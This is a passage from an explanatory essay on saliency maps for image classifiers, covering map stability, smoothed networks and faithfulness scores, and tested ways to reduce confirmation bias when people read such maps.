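The less sharply $H$ bends, the less the map can change between the two pictures. Their training method is meant to have the same effect in deep networks. When they added noise to pictures without changing the predictions, the maps from the smoothed networks changed the least.

However, this result is about how smoothly the map changes from one picture to the next, not between neighbouring pixels. In the one-layer model, every map is a multiple of $w$, so if the weights alternate between 5 and −5, every map is a pattern of specks, however stable it is. Stability also doesn't make a method useful, since a method that always drew the same disc in the middle of the picture would be stable.

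Stability also depends on the measure. Bhusal and colleagues compared changes in the maps with changes in the class scores, and on this measure adversarial training made the maps less stable. The added smoothing restored some of the stability, but the ordinary network's maps were still the most stable on all three datasets.

Another argument for smooth maps is that they are easier to use. In the husky experiment, people learned the classifier's bad rule better from Grad-CAM than from finer maps. Zhang and colleagues had 155 people identify objects in slightly blurred photographs. The error rate was 18.2% with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% with those of the network trained to produce the expected maps. This helps someone who wants to know what is in the picture, but the charity wants to know whether its classifier relies on a logo, and a map that draws everyone's attention to the dog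 is less helpful for that.

The strongest argument for smooth maps is that some networks may really use more compact evidence. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, which could give their maps more structure. A smooth map of such a network might accurately depict a better-behaved model. On the ROAD test of faithfulness, gradient maps of the smoothed network scored 0.24 on CIFAR-10, against 0.20 for the ordinary one. This is weak support because ROAD tends to favour smooth maps. On Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients scored slightly lower for the smoothed network than for the ordinary one.

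This argument supports smoothness only when it comes from the model, not from a method that draws a smooth map for every model. Changing the model can also make it less accurate. On Imagenette, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of pictures correctly and the smoothed one 66.6%. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that a model uses sensible evidence, as Carter's results showed.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

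One possible remedy is to write down a prediction before seeing the map. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (Lin, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which people drew better conclusions from data if they first sketched what they expected to see. The sketch gave them something definite to compare with the data.

Writing down expectations before looking at a saliency map could backfire. Zhang's and Schneider's participants marked what they expected first, but the researchers then used those marks as a standard for judging the maps. Neither study included a group that made no marks, so neither tested whether marking reduces bias. If someone at the charity writes "the map should cover the dog" and it does, she has only put her expectation in writing. It would be more useful to also write down what the map should look like if the classifier uses the logo. If both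 predictions are "a patch on the dog", she knows before looking that the map can't show which one the classifier uses.

Another approach is to show maps for rival classes side by side. In HIVE's main task, people saw a photograph and four candidate classes, each with its own map but no name, and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was correct. When the network was wrong, they were right only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so comparing maps didn't help in the cases where people most needed help.

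When the network was wrong, people shown the rival maps could tell which class it had chosen 53.6% of the time. This suggests that the maps carried information about the network's choice but little about whether that choice was justified. Kim and colleagues argue that the four-way task reduces confirmation bias because people have to consider several explanations at once. That seems likely, but they didn't measure bias in both formats on a common scale.

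They also ran the four-way task on ImageNet with and without the photograph's correct label, to test whether it matters if people know what the picture shows.

| Accuracy with Grad-CAM maps | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction was correct | 51.2% | 49.2% |
| Network's prediction was wrong | 30.0% | 27.2% |

Surprisingly, the correct label didn't help at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may lead people to prefer maps that locate the named object well, even when this is a poor guide to the right choice. The mechanism predicts this, but differences of two or three points between groups of 50 could easily be chance. Still, hiding the label has no downside and removes one source of expectation.

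Slowing people down has shown some promise with ordinary charts. Lin and colleagues had 87 students read bar charts as finished images or as videos of a hand drawing them step by step. Some charts covered neutral topics, such as a skin cream, and others covered topics people often have opinions about, such as a ban on handguns. The videos doubled the odds of a correct reading for the opinion topics but made no clear difference for the neutral ones.

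The difference between the two kinds of topic was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The students also reported their opinions after reading the charts, so the charts could have influenced what they reported. Even so, the estimated share of answers that were wrong and agreed with the student's opinion fell from 16% to 10%.

One could build up a saliency map in the same way, from the highest-scoring pixels to the lowest, but Lin's study doesn't show whether that would help. Careful readers can find the correct answer in a bar chart, but they may not be able to find it in a saliency map, because the method may have smoothed away a detail such as a logo.
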